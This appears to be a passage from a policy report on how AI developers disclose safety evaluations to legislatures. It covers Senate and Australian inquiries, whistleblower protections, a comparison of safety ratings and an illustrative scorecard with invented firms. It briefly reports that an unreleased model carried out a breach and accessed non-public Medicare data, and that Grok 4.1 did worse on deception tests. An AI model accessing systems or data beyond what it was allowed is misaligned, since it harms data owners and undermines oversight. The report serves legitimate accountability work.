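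| **Australian Senate** | Attendance and documents, by summons | Up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company | A small fine for a large company, and no practical power over people abroad |

On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. In a six-page letter, he posed 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its account. He also objected that the outside investigators could not query the unreleased model involved in 95% of the attack activity. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*) that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed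 report.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before the deadline. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. Painter was an independent witness, but senators could not check his evidence against written answers they might have received a day later. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. By early December, it appeared that no reply from OpenAI to the 16 questions and no Senate subpoena had been made public.

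California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and subpoenaed OpenAI on the same day as the hearing. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the subpoena is part of an inquiry into several incidents and that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. A legislature may not see what the company hands over, because the attorney general is gathering evidence for possible enforcement.

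Congress may use its own powers more often after 3 January 2027, when Democrats gain the power to subpoena (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so whether his questions are pursued depends partly on his successor. Maggie Hassan, who will lead the full committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security.

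AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that an Australian Senate inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear. An unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, instead.

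Kwon apologised and told the inquiry that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, and that Kwon supported mandatory reporting of breaches. The hearing produced commitments that Australian officials can follow up. OpenAI probably made them more to repair its standing than because of the committee's formal powers, since a fine of A$25,000 would hardly worry the company.

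British committees have sometimes found a way around the limit on their powers over people abroad. In 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation, the committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from an American software executive who was visiting London. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google in 2025 could not use such powers because they signed as individuals.

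The Hawley investigation and the Sydney hearing both concerned incidents during testing, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to questions about a routine evaluation report. Each case involved an identifiable victim, heavy press coverage and a company that needed to explain itself. A committee asking why a developer left out one biology test would have none of these advantages. It would do better to send the same written questions after every major release, so that a refusal stands out against other companies' answers.

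### When employees can go to legislators

An employee who wants to take evaluation results to a legislator faces the questions of whether the disclosure is lawful and whether the law bars the employer from retaliating. In the United States, no general law forbids private employees from telling a member of Congress about unclassified safety problems. But an employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the results may include trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover reports of a release decision that is dangerous but lawful.

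Protection from retaliation depends on the employer and the subject:

- **Federal contractors.** Staff may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to a federal contract, to a member of Congress or a committee's representative. Several leading AI developers have held federal contracts, though work for intelligence agencies follows different rules.
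- **Companies listed on a stock exchange.** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules to Congress. This could cover false safety claims made to investors.
- **Federal employees.** Staff at the government's testing centre have a statutory right to give information to Congress, but must still follow the rules on classified material and companies' secrets.
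- **California employees.** State law protects people who testify to a legislative inquiry about a suspected violation.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 to protect AI workers who report serious dangers to Congress, even if no law has been broken. Without such protection, an employee can ask a committee for a subpoena, because a private confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a witness from complying with one. The employee could still lose their job.

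British workers can make a protected disclosure to a member of the House of Commons on many listed subjects, if they reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that disclosure is in the public interest. Punishing someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee is also a crime in Britain. In Australia, a company employee normally has to report to a regulator first, wait 90 days and give written notice before going to a member of parliament. The wait does not apply if there is substantial and imminent danger to health or safety. Australian law separately protects witnesses who give evidence to a parliamentary committee.

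Every country has separate rules for classified results. In the United States, an employee can lawfully give them only to people authorised to receive them, and only through a secure channel. The employee should contact the relevant committee before sending anything.

Employees can often help a committee obtain a document without taking it themselves. If an employee can lawfully give the committee the title, date and author of an internal safeguards report, that may be enough for the committee to request it from the company. This usually carries less legal risk than copying files, and the company cannot dispute the origin of a report it supplied. Anyone considering even this step should first speak to a lawyer who does not work for the employer.

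## How existing ratings compare the companies

A committee without the staff to check every system card can consult published ratings of AI developers. Four of them partly cover the disclosure of evaluations, but none scores what companies tell legislatures. Each rating measures different things, so a company can rank near the top of one and at the bottom of another.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their general safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation (general-purpose) models, from training data to economic effects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the written commitments of 12 companies. It was produced for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies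 how AI companies manage risk. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses language models to judge how completely developers have documented 50 models.

| Rating | What it counts | Who scores, and from what evidence | Weights | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety Index**, Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators in six domains, including testing, frameworks, governance and harm | Seven outside experts, from public documents and a company survey | None fixed within a domain; the six domains count equally | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |
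| **Transparency Index**, Wan and colleagues | 100 indicators of disclosure about data, computing, the model and its use | The researchers, from seven companies' own reports and their own searches for the other six | One point per indicator | From 95 (IBM) to 14 (xAI and Midjourney); average 41 |
| **Framework study**, Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria for commitments on managing risk | The researchers, from published safety frameworks | Different weights for different criteria | From 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere); median 18% |
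| **Atlas**, Mamirov and colleagues | How detailed the documentation is on each of a list of topics | Three language models by majority vote, from web searches | 45 of 100 points for safety tests and critical risks | About 80% for xAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; below 60% for most developers |

### Promises to share results

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of each framework. Scores for commitments to share evaluation results ranged from 0% to Anthropic's 77%. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. These four scores are high for the study, where the best overall score among the twelve companies was Anthropic's 34% and a company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached only 54%.

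All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports without suppression, though this does not show that companies suppress reports. SecureBio, for example, disclosed how little time it had with Astra. The Future of Life Institute describes some evaluators' terms. OpenAI lets them freely publish tests of a released model but requires its approval for results from before the release. Anthropic lets them publish after it reviews and possibly redacts their work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say on what their own model reports include about outside tests. Evaluators can therefore publish a good deal in practice, but without a written commitment, a company could tighten the terms before its next release.

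High scores for commitments should also be read with some caution, because Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for making a commitment and did not assess whether they kept it. They found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a company has broken a commitment. Some companies had also weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

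The frameworks have changed since that study. The Future of Life Institute says that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. An aide who cites a score from December 2025 should check that the commitment behind it is still in the current framework.

The Safety Index also grades frameworks, and Anthropic came first there too, with a B-. This only weakly confirms the earlier result, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although its own panel did the grading. The B- and the 34% are not directly comparable, because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades, while the panel graded later versions of the frameworks on its own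 scale.

One indicator in the Safety Index covers companies' promises to tell governments about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. SB 53 already required it to report some incidents, so its answer describes company policy, not legal duties. Anthropic has published a procedure for reporting incidents within the deadlines set by Californian and European law.

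### What companies publish about their tests

For a legislator interested in evaluation results, the most useful part of the Safety Index is the set of grading sheets the Future of Life Institute prepared for its panel. They record which tests each company reported for its leading model, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, three months before Astra's release. The table below covers five risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and other misalignment, and manipulation of people.

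| Company and model | Risk areas with reported tests | Outside testers named | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, Claude Opus 4.7 | All five | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| **OpenAI**, GPT-5.5 | Four; none on manipulation | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the British and American government testers | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind**, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ |
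| **Meta**, Muse Spark | Four; none on manipulation | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | D+ |
| **xAI**, Grok 4.1 | Four; none on AI research | None | D- |
| **Z.ai**, GLM-5 | None in any detail | None; the company confirmed that it had commissioned no such tests | F |
| **Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral** | None | None | F |

The grades do not follow directly from the sheets. Two panel members considered OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest, and the Index ranks the company first in this domain, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported manipulation tests and OpenAI did not. The published comments mention this gap as a weakness of Meta's work but not of OpenAI's. The panel may have had good reasons, such as the depth of OpenAI's other tests or the variety of its outside testers. Readers cannot find out, because the individual grades are confidential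 and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

None of the nine companies reported that an independent expert had reviewed its safety evaluations, and none had run a controlled trial of how much its current model helps people cause harm. Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each described several elicitation techniques. xAI mentioned only that it had tested versions without safeguards, and the other four companies gave no information about elicitation.

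OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an external evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. That is at most 15 working days, five fewer than the European Code recommends. Because these figures are maximums, they are little evidence of how long a typical evaluator had.

Striking claims in the Index are worth checking against the sheets before an aide quotes them. The main text describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether its external tests came before or after broad internal use (they finished afterwards). But Meta's sheet records that its external tests were complete before broad internal use began. A legislator who relied on the main text could wrongly criticise Meta for not disclosing this.

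The companies in the Transparency Index scored 32% on disclosure about risks, compared with an average of 41% across all indicators. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail about the methods for anyone to repeat the tests. The low score is therefore probably due more to missing details than to missing tests, which fits Reed and colleagues' results with the STREAM checklist. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, the problem behind OpenAI's doubts about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

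The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The fall overstates any decline in openness, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but not in 2025.

The Atlas points to gaps in safety documentation across a wider range of developers. Mamirov and colleagues added up the points that all 50 models lost on each topic. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, or 200 in total, and the models lost 148. They lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. These figures are a poor guide to frontier developers because they cover AI models in general, including image models,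 for which a test of deception may make little sense.

The Atlas gives five points each to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and seven to the training dataset. It gives one point to the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses. It has no separate item for capability thresholds, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or the terms on which outside evaluators worked. A developer could therefore score well without disclosing the information a committee would need to check the developer's conclusions.

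### Where the safety of the model enters the grade

The framework study measures what companies promise, while the Transparency Index and the Atlas measure what they publish. The Safety Index covers both and adds evidence about harm. Its Current Harms domain includes models' benchmark scores, serious incidents and military use. Legislators may reasonably care about these, but including them makes the overall grade a poor measure of disclosure.

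Risk Assessment makes up only a sixth of the overall grade. If OpenAI had published evaluations thorough enough to raise its grade in that domain from C+ to A, with no change elsewhere, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.28 points, from 2.28 to 2.56, and its overall grade from C to C+.

Even the Risk Assessment grade mixes the quality of the testing with the danger of the model. The Future of Life Institute told the panel that an A meant comprehensive evaluations with independent review and "no serious harm potential", so a company that tested its model very well and reported a dangerous ability would not fit the description. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking is valuable to a legislature, and a rating of disclosure should reward the company for publishing it, whatever it implies about the model.

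The Information Sharing domain is also easy to misread, because evaluation results come under Risk Assessment instead. The ten Information Sharing indicators cover matters such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model, has signed the European Code, supports AI safety laws, and answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. Another is whether the company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing is therefore weak evidence of how well it reports its tests, for which it received a C+.

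The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or discloses little. It also has to assume that company reports are true. A low grade may be fair criticism of a company's openness, but it is weaker evidence that the company's model is unsafe. Likewise, IBM's score of 95 in the Transparency Index shows that it publishes a great deal, but not that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

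### Why xAI scores 14 in one rating and about 80 in another

xAI shares last place in the Transparency Index but is among the leaders in the Atlas. Both ratings claim to measure transparency, both give a score out of 100, and they appeared in the same month.

Timing is part of the explanation. Wan and colleagues finished their scoring before October 2025, when one of them, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google. They cannot have used xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which is dated 17 November. Mamirov and colleagues consulted that card in December and found that it concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack, risks of misuse, and openness about data and training.

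The Atlas gives many points for most of those subjects. Safety tests and critical risks are worth 45, and basic facts about the model, its inputs and outputs, and its intended uses are worth 31. A developer could therefore get 76 points without disclosing anything about its training data, hardware, energy use or risk mitigations.

A company that published a good account of its safety tests and nothing else would get a low score in the Transparency Index. Twenty of the index's indicators cover training data, and nine cover computing power, including its environmental effects. Many others cover how a company distributes its model, who uses the model and how it affects the economy.

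The ratings also differ in how much detail they require. For each way a company obtains training data, Wan and colleagues ask for the five main sources. In the Atlas, three language models classify the available information on a topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing these judgments with those of human experts, so the scores may be too high. They also do not state how many points a topic earns for a mention alone. The rating cost less than $3 to produce, which makes it easy to repeat often, but a committee should not rely on one of its scores without reading the documents behind it.

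xAI did not prepare a report for the Transparency Index, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of that advantage may come from knowing what the researchers were looking for, and some from more open companies being more willing to take part.

The grading sheets in the Safety Index are more informative about xAI than either total. They show that the company reported tests in four risk areas, named no outside testers and did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level. They also show that, according to xAI's own card, the model did worse than its predecessor on manipulation and deception. Publishing those results would count in xAI's favour in the Atlas, which rates publication, but such honesty can hurt a company in a rating of safety. The Safety Index panel mentioned the "concerning propensities" of Grok 4 when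 it criticised xAI.

### The other companies side by side

Eight companies appear in both the Safety Index and the Transparency Index. In the last column of the table, "about 40" is the average for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and "about 30" is the average for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The "about 40" average and Mistral's score are calculated from the group averages that Wan and colleagues report.

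| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, Risk Assessment | Transparency Index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | About 40 |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | About 40 |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C+ | About 40 |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D+ | About 30 |
| **Alibaba** | D- (0.87) | F | About 30 |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D- | 14 |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | About 30 |
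| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | About 17 |

Both ratings place Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except its rewards for people who report flaws in its AI and its policy on keeping and deleting data. It also disclosed information that OpenAI did not. The framework study ranks Anthropic higher on commitments to share results.

After xAI, DeepSeek is the company whose ratings differ most clearly. The Future of Life Institute found no reported safety tests for DeepSeek's V4 model, yet the group that includes DeepSeek averages twice xAI's score in the Transparency Index. Developers that let others download their models tend to score higher in that index. Readers can learn a fair amount about how such a model was built without learning anything about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

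Letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. The Safety Index appears to round down, so a company needs 2.7 points for a B-, 2.3 for a C+ and 0.7 for a D-. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same grade although 0.27 points separate them. One sentence in the Index gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables give it a C, which fits its score. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, mistakenly swaps two companies in the ranking, listing DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth.

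Comparisons between countries need particular care because Chinese companies often work to government standards and draft rules, while American companies are more likely to publish voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute therefore gave its panel a summary of Chinese regulation, and suggested that this regulation may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few public promises. The regulation is a less convincing excuse for not publishing test results because, according to the same summary, China has no binding national rule that deals specifically with frontier risks.

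### How companies have responded

Mistral, which came last in the Safety Index, disputed its grade, telling AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing AI. Some indicators do fit Mistral badly because it lets users download and modify its models. It has much less control, for example, over whether users remove a model's safeguards.

The objection does not explain why the grading sheets record no tests of dangerous capabilities for Mistral Large 3. Such tests arguably matter more for a model that its developer cannot recall. Mistral also did badly in the Transparency Index, where developers of downloadable models usually do better. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about its survey without getting an answer, NDTV reports.

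Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Declining counted directly against a company's rating, because answering the survey is one of the indicators. It also left the panel with less evidence, since much of what the Future of Life Institute knows about evaluators' access and freedom to publish comes from the companies' replies. Some of those replies reflect poorly on the companies, such as OpenAI's statement about notifying governments.

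Companies have also responded to the Transparency Index by disclosing more. Wan and colleagues explain that for the first edition, in 2023, the researchers sent companies their scores and let them object before publication. For the second, in 2024, they asked companies to write their own reports. Every company that took part in both years published new information, and on average companies did so for 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

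The improvement did not last. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, partly because the indicators changed. Five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low place but gain little from a high one. If so, a rating can discourage the worst secrecy but will probably not lead a top company to publish much more than its competitors.

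### What the ratings miss about legislatures

None of the four ratings scores companies on disclosing evaluation results to a legislature. Wan and colleagues and Mamirov and colleagues both look at public information, so a company that sent a committee a full confidential report would gain nothing in either rating. Stelling and colleagues credit companies for promising to share results, but a company could share them widely without including any legislators.

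Two indicators in the Safety Index come closer to measuring disclosure to legislatures. The one on notifying governments covers reports of serious incidents and dangerous capabilities, but the recipients it names are government testing institutes, other companies and the public. The other covers a company's part in shaping AI safety laws and takes testimony into account, but it concerns the company's position on regulation. An executive could therefore improve the company's grade by testifying in favour of a strict law without giving the committee any test results. OpenAI lost credit with reviewers for opposing SB 53, although that opposition has no bearing on how candidly it reports its tests.

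The ratings also do not establish whether a company has obeyed the law. The Future of Life Institute gave its panel extracts from SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Code, but only as background. Whether a company's grade is a C+ or an F, it may have broken a reporting duty or met all the duties that apply to it.

A committee could ask the Future of Life Institute for a better measure of how companies answer legislatures, since the Institute invites regulators and policy professionals to suggest where more precise indicators would make the Index more useful to them. The Institute could add this indicator fairly easily because it already sends companies a 35-question survey. The survey could ask which committees received results in the past year, on what dates and in what form, and whether the company refused any request. Committees could then check the answers against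 their own records, whereas the Institute cannot check most of what companies tell it.

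## Building a scorecard for disclosure to legislatures

Two committee aides could score the companies without waiting for the Future of Life Institute to add an indicator. A watchdog could do the same with the committee's cooperation. The scorecard below is an illustration with three invented firms, and anyone who wants to use its indicators should first try them on real disclosures.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several measures into one score, advises defining what to measure before looking for data. This scorecard measures how well a company informs a legislature about its pre-deployment evaluations. How dangerous the model is does not affect the score, so a company loses no points for reporting an alarming result. The OECD also warns that a single score can hide serious failings, which is a reason to publish the component scores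 alongside the total.

### Five criteria and their indicators

Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Yes-or-no indicators | Asked about |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Does the committee have a dated record of receiving the document? Does the document contain test results? | The document as a whole; a "no" to either gives 0, and otherwise the formula below applies |
| **Content** | Does the document give the result, the number of attempts and the threshold for concern? Does it identify the model version tested and the safeguards in place? | Each of five risk areas |
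| **Legibility to legislators** | After reading the first page, can the reader say what the model did and under what conditions? Can the reader name the main thing the tests left unknown? | Each of five aides who have not seen the full report |
| **Independent checking** | Did an outside evaluator run its own tests? Could the evaluator publish its findings, apart from cuts for security? | Each of five risk areas |
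| **Answers to follow-up** | Did the company reply within 30 days? Did the reply contain the fact the committee asked for? | Each of five standard written questions |

Every criterion except timing therefore has ten answers, and each "yes" is worth 0.1. The risk areas are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation.

Raters need more guidance than the question alone. Wan and colleagues give each of their indicators a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. For the evaluator's freedom to publish, the notes could use an arrangement from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), in which the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. That arrangement would earn a "yes", but a contract requiring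 the developer's approval of the report would not.

The indicator on the model version requires only a name that refers to one fixed version, which is less than a committee might like. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer online access to their models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety documents. If the indicator required such proof, all nine would score zero, so it could set a target but could not distinguish between the companies. Even the weaker requirement excludes some names in common use, such as "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek kept while it replaced the model behind it several times.

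Legibility takes the most effort of any criterion to score because it has to be tested on readers. PEFA's *Dimension 9.1. Scoring*, part of a method for assessing how governments manage their finances, has assessors comment on accessible language and on summaries of large documents, but leaves those comments out of the score. Testing a disclosure on five aides, as suggested earlier for draft summaries, takes an afternoon and does not depend on a rater's taste.

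### The timing formula

Let *d* be the number of days before release on which the committee received the document. If the document came late, *d* is negative. The timing score is:

0.5 + *d*/60, held between 0 and 1

A document scores 1 if it arrives 30 days before release, 0.5 if it arrives on release day, and 0 if it arrives 30 days after release. As before, release means the first access by an outside user who is not a tester.

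The company nominates one document, and the scorer uses it for both timing and content. A company that followed the June 2027 calendar could nominate the draft report it sent a week before release and score 0.62. The preliminary notice it sent five weeks earlier would earn no points, because it contains no results. A committee that values such notices should record them separately.

The formula lowers a document's score gradually the later it arrives, with no sharp deadline. International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2023 Methodology* (2024), which describes how the nonprofit rates 125 countries on budget openness, never counts a budget proposal as publicly available if the government releases it after the legislature has approved it. By then legislators can no longer amend it. A committee can still make some use of a late AI evaluation, so a gradual penalty seems fairer. But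 it barely penalizes short delays. A report one day late scores only 0.03 less than a report one day early, even though the late one violates the state laws. A committee that objects to this could give every late document a zero.

### Scoring three invented firms

Firm A publishes a thorough report on release day, but few aides can follow its first page. Firm B sends a thin, readable brief 30 days before release and has had little outside testing. Firm C reports 21 days after release, so its timing score is 0.5 − 21/60 = 0.15.

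| Criterion | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| **Content** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Legibility** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Independent checking** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Follow-up** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With equal weights, the total is the ordinary average:

- Firm A: (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 2.90 ÷ 5 = 0.58
- Firm B: (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 3.10 ÷ 5 = 0.62
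- Firm C: (0.15 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 2.25 ÷ 5 = 0.45

If the committee cares most about content and independent checking, it gives those criteria the most weight. It then multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds up the results.

| Criterion | Weight | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.0225 |
| **Content** | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
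| **Legibility** | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| **Independent checking** | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| **Follow-up** | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | **0.69** | **0.53** | **0.50** |

Firm B ranks first with equal weights, and Firm A ranks first with the second set, although neither firm has changed anything. Firm C ranks last with both. A newspaper could truthfully call either A or B the most open company, so a committee should not read much into first place here.

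A small change in the weights can reverse the order of A and B. With weights of 0.19, 0.24, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.18, which are close to equal, both score 0.60. Any further move towards the second set puts A ahead.

Firm C is securely last with equal weights, but with the second set it trails B by only about 0.02. If the committee moved another 0.05 of weight from timing to content, C would pass B, 0.53 to 0.50. A, however, beats C under any weights that give legibility less than a third of the total. The committee could therefore say with some confidence that A informed it better than C, but it should be more cautious about ranking B against C.

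The OECD recommends this kind of test, in which the builder recalculates the totals with other plausible weights and shows how much each rank changes. With three firms and five criteria, an aide can do it in a spreadsheet.

### Choosing the weights

The OECD points out that equal weights are still weights, and that all weights are essentially value judgements. Weights can also enter a score without anyone choosing them. In the Open Budget Survey, the transparency score is a simple average of 109 questions. The government's budget proposal accounts for about half the score because 54 of the questions concern it, while four concern the citizens' version of the budget. The International Budget Partnership defends this by arguing that the proposal matters most. If a committee averaged all its answers together and then added ten questions on content, it would give content more weight in the same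 way, perhaps without noticing.

In a weighted average, the weights also determine how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, one extra "yes" on content is worth the same as six days of earlier delivery. With the second set, it is worth 16 days. If Firm B waited until release day and used the 30 days to raise its content score to Firm A's 0.9, its total under equal weights would stay at 0.62, because it would lose as much on timing as it gained on content. Under the second set, its total would rise from 0.53 to 0.65. The committee should therefore choose the weights with their influence on companies' behavior in mind.

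A committee that hopes to question a company before launch has reason to weight timing heavily, while one drafting a statute has more use for independently checked detail. Mamirov and colleagues argue for unequal weights because, in their data, an unweighted score did not show gaps in the riskiest areas.

One method in the OECD's handbook is to have each participant divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. It works best with no more than ten or twelve indicators, so five criteria are manageable. Each committee member could divide 100 points before seeing any company's scores, and the committee could publish the average, highest and lowest weight for each criterion. Members who disagree about the weights can then see whether their disagreement affects the ranking.

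### Checking whether two raters agree

If two aides read the same report and give different answers, the score depends partly on who read it. The committee should test for this before it publishes anything. Two aides could separately answer the ten content questions for each of five reports, making 50 items. Suppose they agree on 40 items, and each marks 30 as disclosed.

| | Second rater: disclosed | Second rater: not disclosed |
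|---|---|---|
| **First rater: disclosed** | 25 | 5 |
| **First rater: not disclosed** | 5 | 15 |

The two raters agree on 80% of the items, but they would agree on some items even if they guessed. Each marks 60% of the items as disclosed. If they guessed independently at that rate, they would both say "disclosed" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the items and both say "not disclosed" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

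Cohen's kappa removes this part. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it as the share of agreement left after chance agreement has been taken out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 ÷ 0.48 = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A widely used scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses it, acknowledges that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

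The aides disagreed on ten items across five reports, an average of two per report. If both disagreements on a report went the same way, the aides' content scores for that firm would differ by 0.2. With equal weights, this would move the firm's total by 0.04, which equals Firm B's lead over Firm A. With the second set of weights, it would move the total by 0.08, which is about half of Firm A's lead over Firm B but more than three times Firm B's lead over Firm C.

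Percentage agreement can be especially misleading when almost every item gets the same answer. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York guide, gives the example of doctors who each rate 80% of treatments as appropriate and would agree 68% of the time by chance. Suppose the two aides still agreed on 40 items but each marked 45 as disclosed. They would then disagree about every item that either thought was missing. Chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Because kappa depends so much on how common each answer is, *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests* reports the percentage agreement beside it, and a committee should do the same.

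A low kappa usually points to a vague indicator. The first content indicator has three parts, so one aide might accept a result without a threshold while the other rejects it. The committee can split the indicator or add an example, then repeat the trial on reports the aides have not yet read. A high kappa does not show that the indicator is good, since two aides can agree perfectly about something unimportant.

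Abraham and Bucknall used a check that takes less work. One person scored every company and linked each score to a passage in a public document, and a co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores. This audit finds unsupported scores, but it cannot measure how often a second rater would independently give the same score. A small office could do the kappa trial once and use audits after that.

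### Confidential disclosures and missing answers

A company may send its best material to the committee in confidence, so an outside scorer cannot see it. In budget surveys, the International Budget Partnership (2022) gives the lowest rating to a document that a government produces only for internal use. That rule suits a measure of public openness, but a scorecard for legislatures needs a different one, because a confidential report may be what the committee asked for.

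If the scorer accepted companies' own accounts of private briefings, though, any company could claim to have disclosed everything. The committee's staff can solve most of this problem by answering the yes-or-no indicators themselves and sending the scorer only the answers, without the briefing material. Majority and minority staff should both sign the answers, since an office that has good access to a company may be generous to it. The scorer counts any claim that the staff haven't confirmed as a "no".

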